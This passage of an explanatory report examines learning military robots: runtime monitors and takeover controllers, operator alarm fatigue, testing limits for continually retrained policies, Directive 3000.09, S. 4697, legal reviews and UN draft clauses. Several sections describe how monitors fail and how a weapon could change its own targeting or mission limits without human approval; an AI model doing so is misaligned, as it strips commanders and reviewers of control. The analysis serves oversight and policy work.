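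For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the check takes 0.2 seconds, roughly the time RoboMonitor needs, the vehicle covers another 2 metres first. The simple controller therefore has to take over at least 12 metres before a ditch. The safety argument does not depend on the learned policy, so the policy can be large and unpredictable.

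But it does depend on the assumptions behind S. On wet clay, where the same vehicle might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 27 metres to stop. If glare hides the ditch from the camera, the calculation may put the vehicle in S when it is already too close. A proof about collisions also doesn't cover other dangers, such as the braking controller stopping the robot in an ambush.

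Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured what a simple takeover could achieve, using a fixed script rather than a verified controller. They saved the simulator's state at intervals and replayed each run many times from the same moment, either letting the policy continue or interrupting it with the script. The script made the arm freeze, lower and release whatever it was holding, and draw back before the policy tried again.

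Of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it continued. With the script available as well, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have had an even chance of success, even with a perfectly timed alarm. In a different test, with a policy that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the script reduced the number of recoverable runs from 50 to 43 out of 51, because it interrupted a policy that would often have recovered by itself.

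The script responds to a loose grip by letting go, which is sensible when the arm is holding a bowl but dangerous when it is halfway through placing explosives. Engineers would have to design a takeover for each job, and sometimes for each stage.

### Operators who ignore alarms and operators who trust too much

Suppose one soldier supervises ten robots, and each makes 20 runs a day. At the rates in the example above, the soldier would see about ten false alarms a day and a real one roughly every five days. Most people would start dismissing the alarms within a week. Something similar has happened in hospitals. The Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, warned in 2013 that most alarms from patient monitors needed no action, and that overwhelmed staff turned them down, switched them off or stopped noticing them.

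People can also trust a machine too much. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The Patriot crew had to catch a rare error in very little time. A person supervising a robot that learned from demonstrations would have the same task, although Patriot itself did not learn that way.

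Learned policies can mislead operators into trusting a robot in another way. An operator who says "pick up the soup" and sees the arm do it will conclude that it follows orders. Fei's experiment with blank instructions shows that some models would have picked up the soup anyway. The operator would discover this only after giving an unexpected order, perhaps the first time that following the order mattered.

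A unit that lowers the alarm threshold catches more failures, but its operators learn to ignore the alarm. Raising the threshold teaches them to assume the robot is safe whenever the alarm is silent. Showing the reason for an alarm may help, because a message such as "Camera image unlike training" gives the operator something to check, which a red light does not. Operators could also practise with deliberate failures, so that they have already acted on an alarm before a real failure occurs.

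### Jammed links and the danger of stopping

Even an attentive operator needs time to correct a robot. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, the radio link adds half a second in each direction, and the operator takes three seconds to look at and understand the picture. The vehicle travels 40 metres before it receives a correction. In the experiments where a person successfully took over from a learning robot, the person was watching that one robot the whole time, whereas a soldier supervising ten robots may be looking at a different screen when one of them needs correcting.

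Jamming makes this worse because it can block both the alarm and the correction. It is also likely to happen when the robot meets conditions unlike its training, because an enemy close enough to jam the robot may also have changed its surroundings with obstacles, smoke or decoys. The monitor and the simpler controller therefore have to run on the robot itself, and a person has to decide beforehand what the robot should do if the link fails.

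When a robot loses the link to its operator, none of its options is safe everywhere. If it waits for the link to return, it may be waiting in the open. If it goes back the way it came, it is on ground it has already crossed, but the enemy may have seen it cross. If it continues the mission, nobody can correct it.

Stopping is usually the safe response for a robot on a factory floor, but in combat a stopped robot is easier to hit or capture, and on a narrow road it blocks everyone behind it. A robot carrying ammunition to a unit under fire may do more harm by stopping than by driving on with an unreliable map. And if robots stop whenever their cameras detect something unfamiliar, an enemy can halt a column of them by putting an unfamiliar object on the road.

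The choice is different for the use of force. If jamming had cut the operator's link in DARPA's test at Fort Knox, the explosive drone could have stayed where it was while the vehicles kept moving to cover. A commander can set separate rules for movement and attack, so that a robot that loses contact may keep driving but may not attack. Holding fire has drawbacks too, especially for a unit relying on the strike, but it does not risk an attack on a target that nobody has checked.

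## Testing and legal review of weapons that learn

A commander who forbids a robot to attack when it loses contact must trust it to obey. An army bases that trust on tests and, for weapons, a legal review. Most of this testing and review happens before the weapon enters service, so a robot that keeps learning afterwards may no longer have the policy that the testers and lawyers examined.

### Why a learned policy is harder to test than written rules

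A tester can check a programmer's rule, such as "if an obstacle is closer than 12 metres, brake", by comparing it with the requirement behind it and putting obstacles at 11.9 and 12.1 metres. The tester can go through the rest of the program in the same way. Large programs have too many combinations to try them all, but when a test fails, the tester can usually find the line responsible.

A learned policy has no lines of code that testers can read as rules for the task. The policy controlling the arm in Zhu's experiments on forgetting had about 2.7 billion parameters, and none of them corresponds to a rule about cups or bowls. Testers also have no full specification to check the parameters against, because engineers tend to use demonstrations when they can't write the task down. Testers can still inspect the software around the policy, including a simple braking controller that takes over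 after an alarm. But to test the policy itself, they mostly have to run it many times and count the failures. This gives a statistical estimate of how often it fails, which applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

### How many runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that a robot fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need a test so long that a robot with p = 0.001 would get through it without a failure at most 5% of the time:

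0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The robot has to complete 2,995 runs without a failure, which takes about 500 hours at ten minutes a run. The number of failure-free runs needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the claimed upper limit on the failure rate, so a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 of them.

A robot that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, ten times better than required, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. Testers can plan from the start to allow one failure, but they then need 4,742 runs to make the same claim.

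### When every update restarts the count

Those 2,995 runs tested only one version of the policy. After retraining, the robot may behave differently even on tasks that nobody meant to change, as Zhu's arm did when it lost the ability to hang up a cup.

Suppose a test team completes 40 runs each working day and the robot never fails. If the team starts testing again with each new version, the time between versions limits how reliable the team can show the robot to be.

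| A new version arrives every | Clean runs on each version | Failure rate the team can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 40 | Above 7.2%, or about 1 in 14 |
| Week | 200 | Above 1.5%, or about 1 in 67 |
| Four weeks | 800 | Above 0.37%, or about 1 in 267 |
| 15 weeks | 3,000 | Above 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

If a robot learns after every run, each run changes it, so its current version has not yet completed any. Even one run without a failure would show only that this version's failure rate is below 95%.

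Requiring engineers to repeat every test after an update is sometimes too strict. If the update changes only a separate module, such as one set of planner settings on Xiao's Jackal robot, the earlier results for the other settings still count. Engineers can also rerun old tests in simulation overnight. But if a network keeps all its skills in the same parameters, they have no easy way to show which results still hold.

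The Army's plan to teach a robot to cross a river during rehearsal has this difficulty on a small scale. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory expected the robot to continually update a numerical estimate of its own ability. Twenty rehearsal crossings without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Any stronger assurance would have to come from the robot's estimate, which also needs testing.

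In its 2019 report on principles for artificial intelligence, the Defense Innovation Board warned that for systems that learn over their lifetime, "challenges remain for continual certification" that they don't learn behaviours outside their intended use. The Pentagon adopted a set of AI principles in February 2020, one of which requires testing and assurance across a system's entire life cycle, even though the Board, its own advisory body, had said that this problem had not been fully solved for systems that keep learning.

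The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter at the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, shows how engineers can keep changing software during a test programme. Its learned controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulators, rather than from demonstrations. DARPA reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

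On average, nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software changed per flight, though this figure doesn't show how much the learned controllers themselves changed. If the software had stayed the same and every flight had gone perfectly, 21 flights would have ruled out failure rates above 13%. With new software on each flight, they would have ruled out much less. Safety depended mainly on the pilots on board, who could switch the controller off at any time. DARPA said that they never had to do so during the dogfights. An army can use the same approach on a test range, but a robot that fights without a crew has no safety pilot.

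### When the tests do not resemble the war

Even a robot that truly meets the standard on the test range may not meet it elsewhere. Suppose smoke drifts across the route in 1% of test runs, and the robot fails in 9% of smoky runs but never in clear air. Its failure rate on the range is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, or slightly below 1 in 1,000. In a battle with smoke on half the runs, the same robot's failure rate is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, or 45 in 1,000.

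A long test would not necessarily reveal the weakness. Of 2,995 runs, only about 30 would be smoky, and the robot has about a 6% chance of passing all 30. Testers can add more smoky runs, but they first have to think of smoke, along with dust, snow, replaced cameras and everything else that might affect the robot.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. Three thousand trips over the same ten routes are closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000, because a robot that can manage a route once can probably manage it again. Enemies also choose conditions deliberately, so once they notice that smoke stops the robots, they will use it on most runs.

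### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. They exclude unarmed platforms, so they would not cover the Husky that learned covert movement or the Jackal that learned from corrections.

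The directive requires realistic tests of weapons against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as software errors. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but tests have to give "sufficient confidence", and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

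After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They also look for new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status, and test the weapon's behaviour in each one. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, such as from searching to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

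That scheme suits software written by hand, where engineers can list the states. Retraining could make a weapon search differently, or mistake more tractors for tanks, without adding a state or changing the transitions between states. The words "any further changes" seem broad enough to cover such retraining, and the directive also requires monitoring to catch changes that need more testing. But the directive doesn't mention weapons that learn after fielding, and testing each lesson would be impractical if the robot learned daily.

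The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. This is sensible, but every quick correction produces a new version with little test evidence of its own.

Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Drones like those in Scout AI's strike video would need the review if the Pentagon meant them to find and attack any vehicle of a certain type, but not if they could only attack a particular vehicle that an operator had selected.

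Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't specify whether retraining counts as changing an algorithm. It seems better to assume that it does, because retraining changes the parameters that determine what the weapon does, but a contractor could argue that the network and the training program are still the same.

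Outsiders can't check how officials apply the test. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### Changes ordered in 2026, and S. 4697

The directive dates from 2012, and as of March 2026 its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version clarified the rules, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new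 version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

The memorandum also orders agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule would bar a contractor from secretly sending a retrained policy to fielded robots, but it would not stop a soldier from teaching a robot.

Three days later Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Much of it would turn the directive's rules into law, but several provisions on change are stricter than the directive's.

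| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | S. 4697 (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|
| New senior review of an approved weapon | If algorithms, targets or other listed features "substantially differ" and fall outside the earlier approval | If they "materially differ" |
| Limits on actions, targets, area and time | Engagements must stay within limits that match the commander's intentions | The same, and the system may not expand the limits without explicit human authorisation |
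| Monitoring after fielding | To identify changes that need more testing | To identify changes that need more testing or a legal review |
| Waiver for urgent need | Yes | No such clause |
| Learning after fielding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The bill's ban on a system widening its own limits is its closest provision to a rule on learning. It would forbid a weapon from adding a new type of target on its own, but not from changing how it recognises an existing type. The bill also exempts systems whose sole purpose is identifying potential targets from most of its requirements, though not from testing. A retrained target recogniser could therefore avoid the new senior review, even though its mistakes may determine whom the weapon attacks.

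The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Senate Armed Services Committee chose text based largely on a rival bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures and near misses. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon had cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

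That text is part of the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, and negotiators have since worked on a final version. If Congress doesn't pass S. 4697 before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Schiff will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with Reed in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

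The Pentagon is trying to shorten some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September forbids the services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a "material change creates new risk". Lawyers should finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The rule against repeat safety reviews saves needless work on a fixed weapon, but someone has to test a weapon that learns before anyone can say whether a change creates new risk.

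### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but still reviews its weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

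Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They judge the weapon's normal expected use and don't have to imagine every misuse. A lawyer can answer most of these questions about a rifle from its design, but needs test results to judge whether an autonomous weapon can be directed at military targets. The target recogniser described earlier, which wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles, might be acceptable on a front-line road but not in a town, so a useful review would have to say where commanders may use it.

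It isn't always obvious what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system, as is the drone that delivers the explosive. On that view, retraining the software would call for a review even if the drones didn't change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide to legal reviews of weapons in 2006. The guide advises states to review existing weapons again when they modify them. The American directive similarly requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases. Neither document explains how much a learned policy has to change before the weapon counts as modified.

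The purpose of a lesson can help determine whether a robot needs another legal review. If a soldier teaches an armed robot to cross a river, its gun and its way of recognising targets stay the same, and a lawyer would probably see little to review. If a soldier corrects its labels for enemy vehicles, the lesson affects how it recognises targets, which the original review had to assess. This distinction is less useful for a large network that drives and recognises targets with the same parameters, because a driving lesson might alter both.

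In-field learning also comes at the wrong time for a legal review. A notice on the UN disarmament office's website for a March 2026 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) event on buying military AI describes procurement as the phase when states conduct legal reviews and assurance. A soldier teaches the robot long after that, and the unit may need the new behaviour within days. Even a 10-day legal review would then finish too late, and it could hardly start without test results.

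### Freezing the weapon, limiting its changes or reviewing it continuously

The simplest approach is to freeze the robot's learned policy before testing and legal review, and to treat any later version as a modified weapon. Civil aviation already works this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in flight.

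The military objection to freezing is that the enemy will keep adapting. If the other side builds a decoy that fools the recogniser, it will fool every frozen copy until a new version arrives. Freezing also fixes only the parameters, so a frozen robot can still fail when conditions change, as the one that couldn't cope with smoke did.

The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Few weapons that learned during an attack would meet that standard. Some weapons that stop learning before they are used might fail it too, which is a reason to consider how predictable a weapon is as well as whether it learns. The word "sufficiently" makes the standard hard to apply, because two states could look at the same 2,995 runs and disagree about whether they were enough.

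Others would let a system change within limits its makers set in advance. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes and how it will test them, and changes that follow the approved plan don't need a new application. A weapons reviewer could similarly let a unit adjust how a robot drives while keeping its target types, area of operation and permitted time fixed. S. 4697's ban on a system expanding its own limits follows the same idea.

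Whether this works depends on the limit. Xiao's method adjusts eight planner settings, so an engineer could cap the top speed and test the extremes. A network with billions of parameters has no equivalent settings, and a small change in its parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. A separate check on the network's commands then has to enforce the limits. Such a check can keep a vehicle inside an area on a map if it has the vehicle's correct position. It can't reliably enforce "do not attack ambulances", because it would depend on the robot's learned ability to recognise an ambulance.

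Continuous review would last for the weapon's whole service life. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, who study weapons law in Australia, argue that lawyers should be involved early in an autonomous weapon's design and keep reviewing the weapon afterwards. Under the monitoring in S. 4697, some changes would go back to lawyers as well as testers.

This fits learning systems best in principle, but it needs more testers and lawyers than armies have, and the proposed cut to the Pentagon's test office would leave even fewer. Reviewers also can't work faster than testers produce evidence. With 200 runs a week, they could approve a new version every week only if they accepted a failure rate of up to 1.5%. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that carries water, but it would be very hard to justify for one that selects targets.

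The most workable arrangement probably combines these methods. A unit could collect lessons in the field, send them to a depot for testing, and receive a new frozen version, with separate limits on where and when the weapon may fire. This arrangement would lose the speed that made learning in the field attractive. For driving and handling, an army might reasonably accept more risk and let soldiers teach robots directly.

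### Who answers for what a soldier taught

Suppose a corporal corrects an armed robot's target recogniser by labelling white pickup trucks as enemy vehicles. In that valley the label is right, because only the enemy drives them. A month later the unit moves to another valley, and the robot destroys a farmer's white pickup and kills him. (This example is hypothetical, and no published military experiment has involved soldiers teaching a robot whom to attack.)

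The corporal taught the lesson that caused the death. But most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the corporal neither meant to harm civilians nor knew where the robot would go next. The army could discipline the corporal for breaking a rule about who may teach the robot, if it had such a rule. A soldier who deliberately taught a robot to attack civilians would be much easier to prosecute.

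The commander sent the robot into the second valley, but the legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit well, because it makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes and the corporal committed none. A commander can still be at fault for using a weapon without finding out what it had learned. S. 4697 would go further by naming a "designated commander" as accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, however much artificial intelligence contributed to it. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, and may not know about the corporal's lesson.

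The developer built a robot that turned one local correction into a general rule. In the United States, however, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors from many design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the product met them. That defence may be harder to use for a learned policy, whose behaviour is not precisely specified. Contractors could also argue, with some justification, that the army changed the product after delivery.

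The state's position is the clearest. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, including corporals who teach robots and officers who deploy them. The farmer's family would not have to show which of them was to blame, but they would have to show that the attack broke the law, and they may not find a court that will hear their case. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states pay compensation for serious wartime harm even when nobody has committed a crime. This would help the family, but a government may treat compensation as a routine expense and change nothing.

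Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves anyone to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be unethical. Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer, replied in 2013 that a human still decides to field the weapon and can be responsible for that decision. His argument is convincing when the commander knows what the weapon is likely to do. It is weaker in the case of the white pickup, because the commander decided without knowing the fact that mattered.

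American policy puts responsibility in the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command and not with outside regulators. Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to accountability and other problems.

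Commanders may also become more removed from individual attacks. Revised American targeting doctrine foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

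Record-keeping could close part of the gap. S. 4697 would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, but it does not expressly require a record of the lessons a robot is taught. An army could log who taught each lesson, where, and for what purpose, and require an officer to approve the lesson again before the robot moves to a new area. The commander in the second valley would then have seen the entry about white pickups before sending the robot in, and could fairly be blamed for ignoring it.

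## How the UN talks on autonomous weapons treat learning systems

Neither the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor Senator Schiff's bill mentions weapons that learn after fielding. At the UN talks in Geneva, however, an expert group drafted a clause in December 2025 to stop a weapon from using machine learning to change the limits of its own mission. The report that the group adopted in September 2026 appears to include a version of that clause, but governments still haven't agreed whether any of it should be binding. The clause also works better against a weapon that widens its own search area than against one that relearns what a target looks like.

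### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the weapons covered by its protocols include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Since 2017 they have sent diplomats and specialists to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that want a treaty work on the same text as governments that don't.

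### How learning entered the talks

In April 2018 China gave the group a position paper that listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it kills regardless of the conditions or the target. The fifth, which China called "evolution", is that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

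Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics. If a weapon must have all five to fit the description, one with an off switch is excluded, however much it learns. A weapon that runs a frozen model is also excluded, because the model does not evolve.

China's 2022 paper used almost the same list of five marks, but now to describe the autonomous weapons that China wanted states to ban. It classed these weapons as unacceptable. Acceptable ones stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. A government could support the ban and still field nearly any learning weapon that engineers are likely to build.

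The ICRC has focused on what the weapon's user can foresee. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC has also contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

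Armies lawfully use weapons that are much less exact than a bullet, so the bullet is a slightly unfair comparison. A mortar crew does not know where each round will land, but it may know from firing trials that half of them land within 50 metres of the aiming point. It can then keep the aiming point far enough from a school. Testers can give a commander a similar figure for a target recogniser that has stopped learning, but if the recogniser keeps learning, the figure starts to go out of date once it learns something new. Under the ICRC's approach, then, learning counts against a weapon when it prevents users from predicting the weapon's effects, even if they can still stop it.

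### What the December 2025 draft required

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator. The description does not mention learning. An unarmed robot such as the Army's covert Husky falls outside it, however the robot learned to move.

Four provisions matter most for learning systems. One prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is close to the ICRC's test. The other three provisions describe only what states "should" do.

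States should control the weapon's effects, for instance by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously. They should ensure that its mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", a condition that covers changes made "through real-time machine learning". They should also review any modification that significantly changes how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have.

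Only the clause on mission parameters mentions machine learning, and readers can easily confuse these with a neural network's parameters. Mission parameters are the limits people set for a task, such as "attack military vehicles on this road between two and four o'clock, three times at most". Training can change every number in a network, and which vehicles the weapon attacks, without changing the wording of that order.

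Suppose the weapon uses the target recogniser from the earlier front-line example, which flagged 810 military vehicles and 2 of the 100 civilian ones, so that about 1 in 400 of the vehicles it flags is civilian. The weapon then learns from its own footage and begins to flag 20 of the 100 civilian vehicles. Now about 1 in 40 of the vehicles it flags is civilian. It is still on the same road during the same two hours, with the same limit of three attacks and the same order to attack military vehicles.

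This weapon has substantially modified its mission parameters if a "type of target" means the set of objects it will attack, but not if it means the label in the order. The first reading makes more sense, since a limit on targets is meant to protect whatever is outside it. But the draft does not define mission parameters, and a government that wanted a weapon to keep adapting could defend the second.

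The words "by the system without human intervention" leave another gap. The corporal who taught a robot that white pickup trucks were enemy vehicles was a human intervening, so the clause would not forbid the lesson. What would count as intervention is less clear if a weapon updated itself by watching soldiers at work. The soldiers would have supplied the example, but they would not have approved the change and might not know that the weapon was learning from them. Requiring a named person to approve each change would settle the question.

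The clause gives real-time learning only as an example, introduced by the word "including". It also covers a weapon that retrains itself overnight, or a planning program that extends its own search area by fixed rules without learning.

The clause on reviews closes part of the gap because it applies whether a person or the weapon made the change. Either the corporal's lesson or the weapon's own drift would need a review if it had a significant impact on targeting. But as with Hegseth's rule on counter-drone weapons, someone has to test the changed weapon to find out whether it needs a review.

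Several smaller provisions would also affect weapons with learned behavior. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, reduce bias in data sets, guard against operators trusting machines too much, and make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time. The draft also required states to take its prohibitions into account when designing and developing a weapon, as well as when using it.

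### Three weapons under the draft

The draft would treat three armed vehicles quite differently. The first runs a model that no longer learns. The second keeps learning which ground it can cross, but the way it recognises targets is fixed. The third keeps learning what a target looks like.

| Provision in the December draft | Frozen model | Relearns terrain | Relearns targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes, where conditions resemble the tests | Usually, unless a new route changes what is near the target | Doubtful, because measured error rates go out of date |
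| The weapon does not significantly modify its own mission parameters | Met, unless fixed rules let it widen its limits | Met if it keeps to its area and time | Depends on what "types of targets" means |
| States review modifications that significantly affect targeting | Applies when a new version affects targeting | Seldom applies, unless driving and targeting share a network | Applies once the effect is significant |

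A frozen model fares best under the draft, but the prohibition still applies if smoke or a different kind of traffic makes the model's effects impossible to anticipate, even though no parameter has changed since the tests.

The terrain learner is a mostly straightforward case. If it gets stuck in wet clay and then learns to avoid it, its targets stay the same. But its new route can still affect civilians. A vehicle that has learned to avoid a muddy road may cut through a farmyard within its authorised area and fire from there, with a house behind the target. The commander can deal with this by marking the farmyard as off limits, which is much easier than checking a neural network.

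The clause on machine learning ought to cover, above all, a weapon that learns what to target, but its wording is least certain for that kind of weapon. The prohibition on effects that users can't anticipate is a better safeguard in this case because it does not depend on the meaning of "mission parameters". A commander who does not know what the weapon has learned since its last test will struggle to show that anyone could anticipate its effects.

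### From "significantly" to "material"

On 28 January 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, discussed the draft online with observers, including campaigners, international organisations and states outside the treaty. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some of them objected to the machine-learning clause and its reference to "significantly" modified parameters. A few also said that because engineers continuously update AI systems, the draft should require new training and technical support after each change. Without new training, a soldier who has learned how a weapon behaves may misjudge an updated version.

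There is good reason to object to "significantly", because it implies that a weapon may make small changes to its own limits without human approval, and small changes add up. For example, if a weapon wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles and retrains itself every night, and each update raises that rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate will reach 8% after 30 nights, even though no single update looks significant.

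Testing each update against the previous night's version might not reveal a gradual decline. On a fresh set of 500 images of civilian vehicles, the original version would wrongly flag about 10 and the next night's version about 11, but chance commonly moves the count by 3 either way. After 30 nights the count would be about 40, an increase testers would easily notice if they compared it with the original. A rule on modification therefore needs to compare the weapon with the version that lawyers and testers approved, rather than with the previous night's version. The December draft does not specify which version to use for the comparison.

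The chair presented a revised text on 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end. According to the machine-made transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), he said that the changes to paragraph 37(d) were mainly stylistic and that the text now used "material" throughout. He preferred it to words such as "substantially", which he said had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity".

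He did not say what paragraph 37(d) covered, but it was almost certainly the clause on mission parameters. The next day Türkiye linked mission parameters to paragraph 36(d), and the number of the paragraph on legal reviews also seems to have dropped by one overnight. The group's final report, listed by UNODA as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the place to check the clause's wording, because the delegates went back into session that evening to finish the text.

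"Material" could be a better word. In contract law and financial regulation, a fact is usually material if it would have affected a reasonable person's decision. Even extending a two-hour mission by five minutes would be material if a convoy of ambulances were due on the road as the two hours ended, because the commander would not have approved the extension. On this reading, a learned change is material if knowing about it would have stopped the commander from sending the weapon out or the lawyer from approving it.

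But the chair did not offer that definition, and the word leaves unclear whether relearning a target counts as changing a mission parameter. The Pentagon's directive and Schiff's bill differ in the same choice of words.

### Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d)

On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye put its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) on record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

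For navigation, this matches the plain meaning of the December clause. It would let the terrain learner keep adapting inside its authorised area and would cover most of the learning described in military researchers' published work.

Self-protection is a more difficult case. A vehicle that reverses away from danger harms nobody, but one that protects itself by firing has to identify threats. If it can relearn what counts as a threat, it is learning what to target. Türkiye did not say whether it meant movement, jamming or gunfire. Its statement does not bind other governments, but Türkiye could cite it if later accused of breaking the rule.

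Türkiye made two further reservations that bear on learning. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, insisted that each state conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. This is understandable because training data can reveal how an army fights, but without the data or independent tests of the weapon, other governments would have little way of checking what a weapon has been taught.

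In December, the wording was that states "should" conduct legal reviews. Türkiye's statement lists the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use "must" in the final text. It does not list paragraph 36, which contains the clause on mission parameters, so that clause may still be a recommendation, though Türkiye said that its list was not complete.

### What the final report left out

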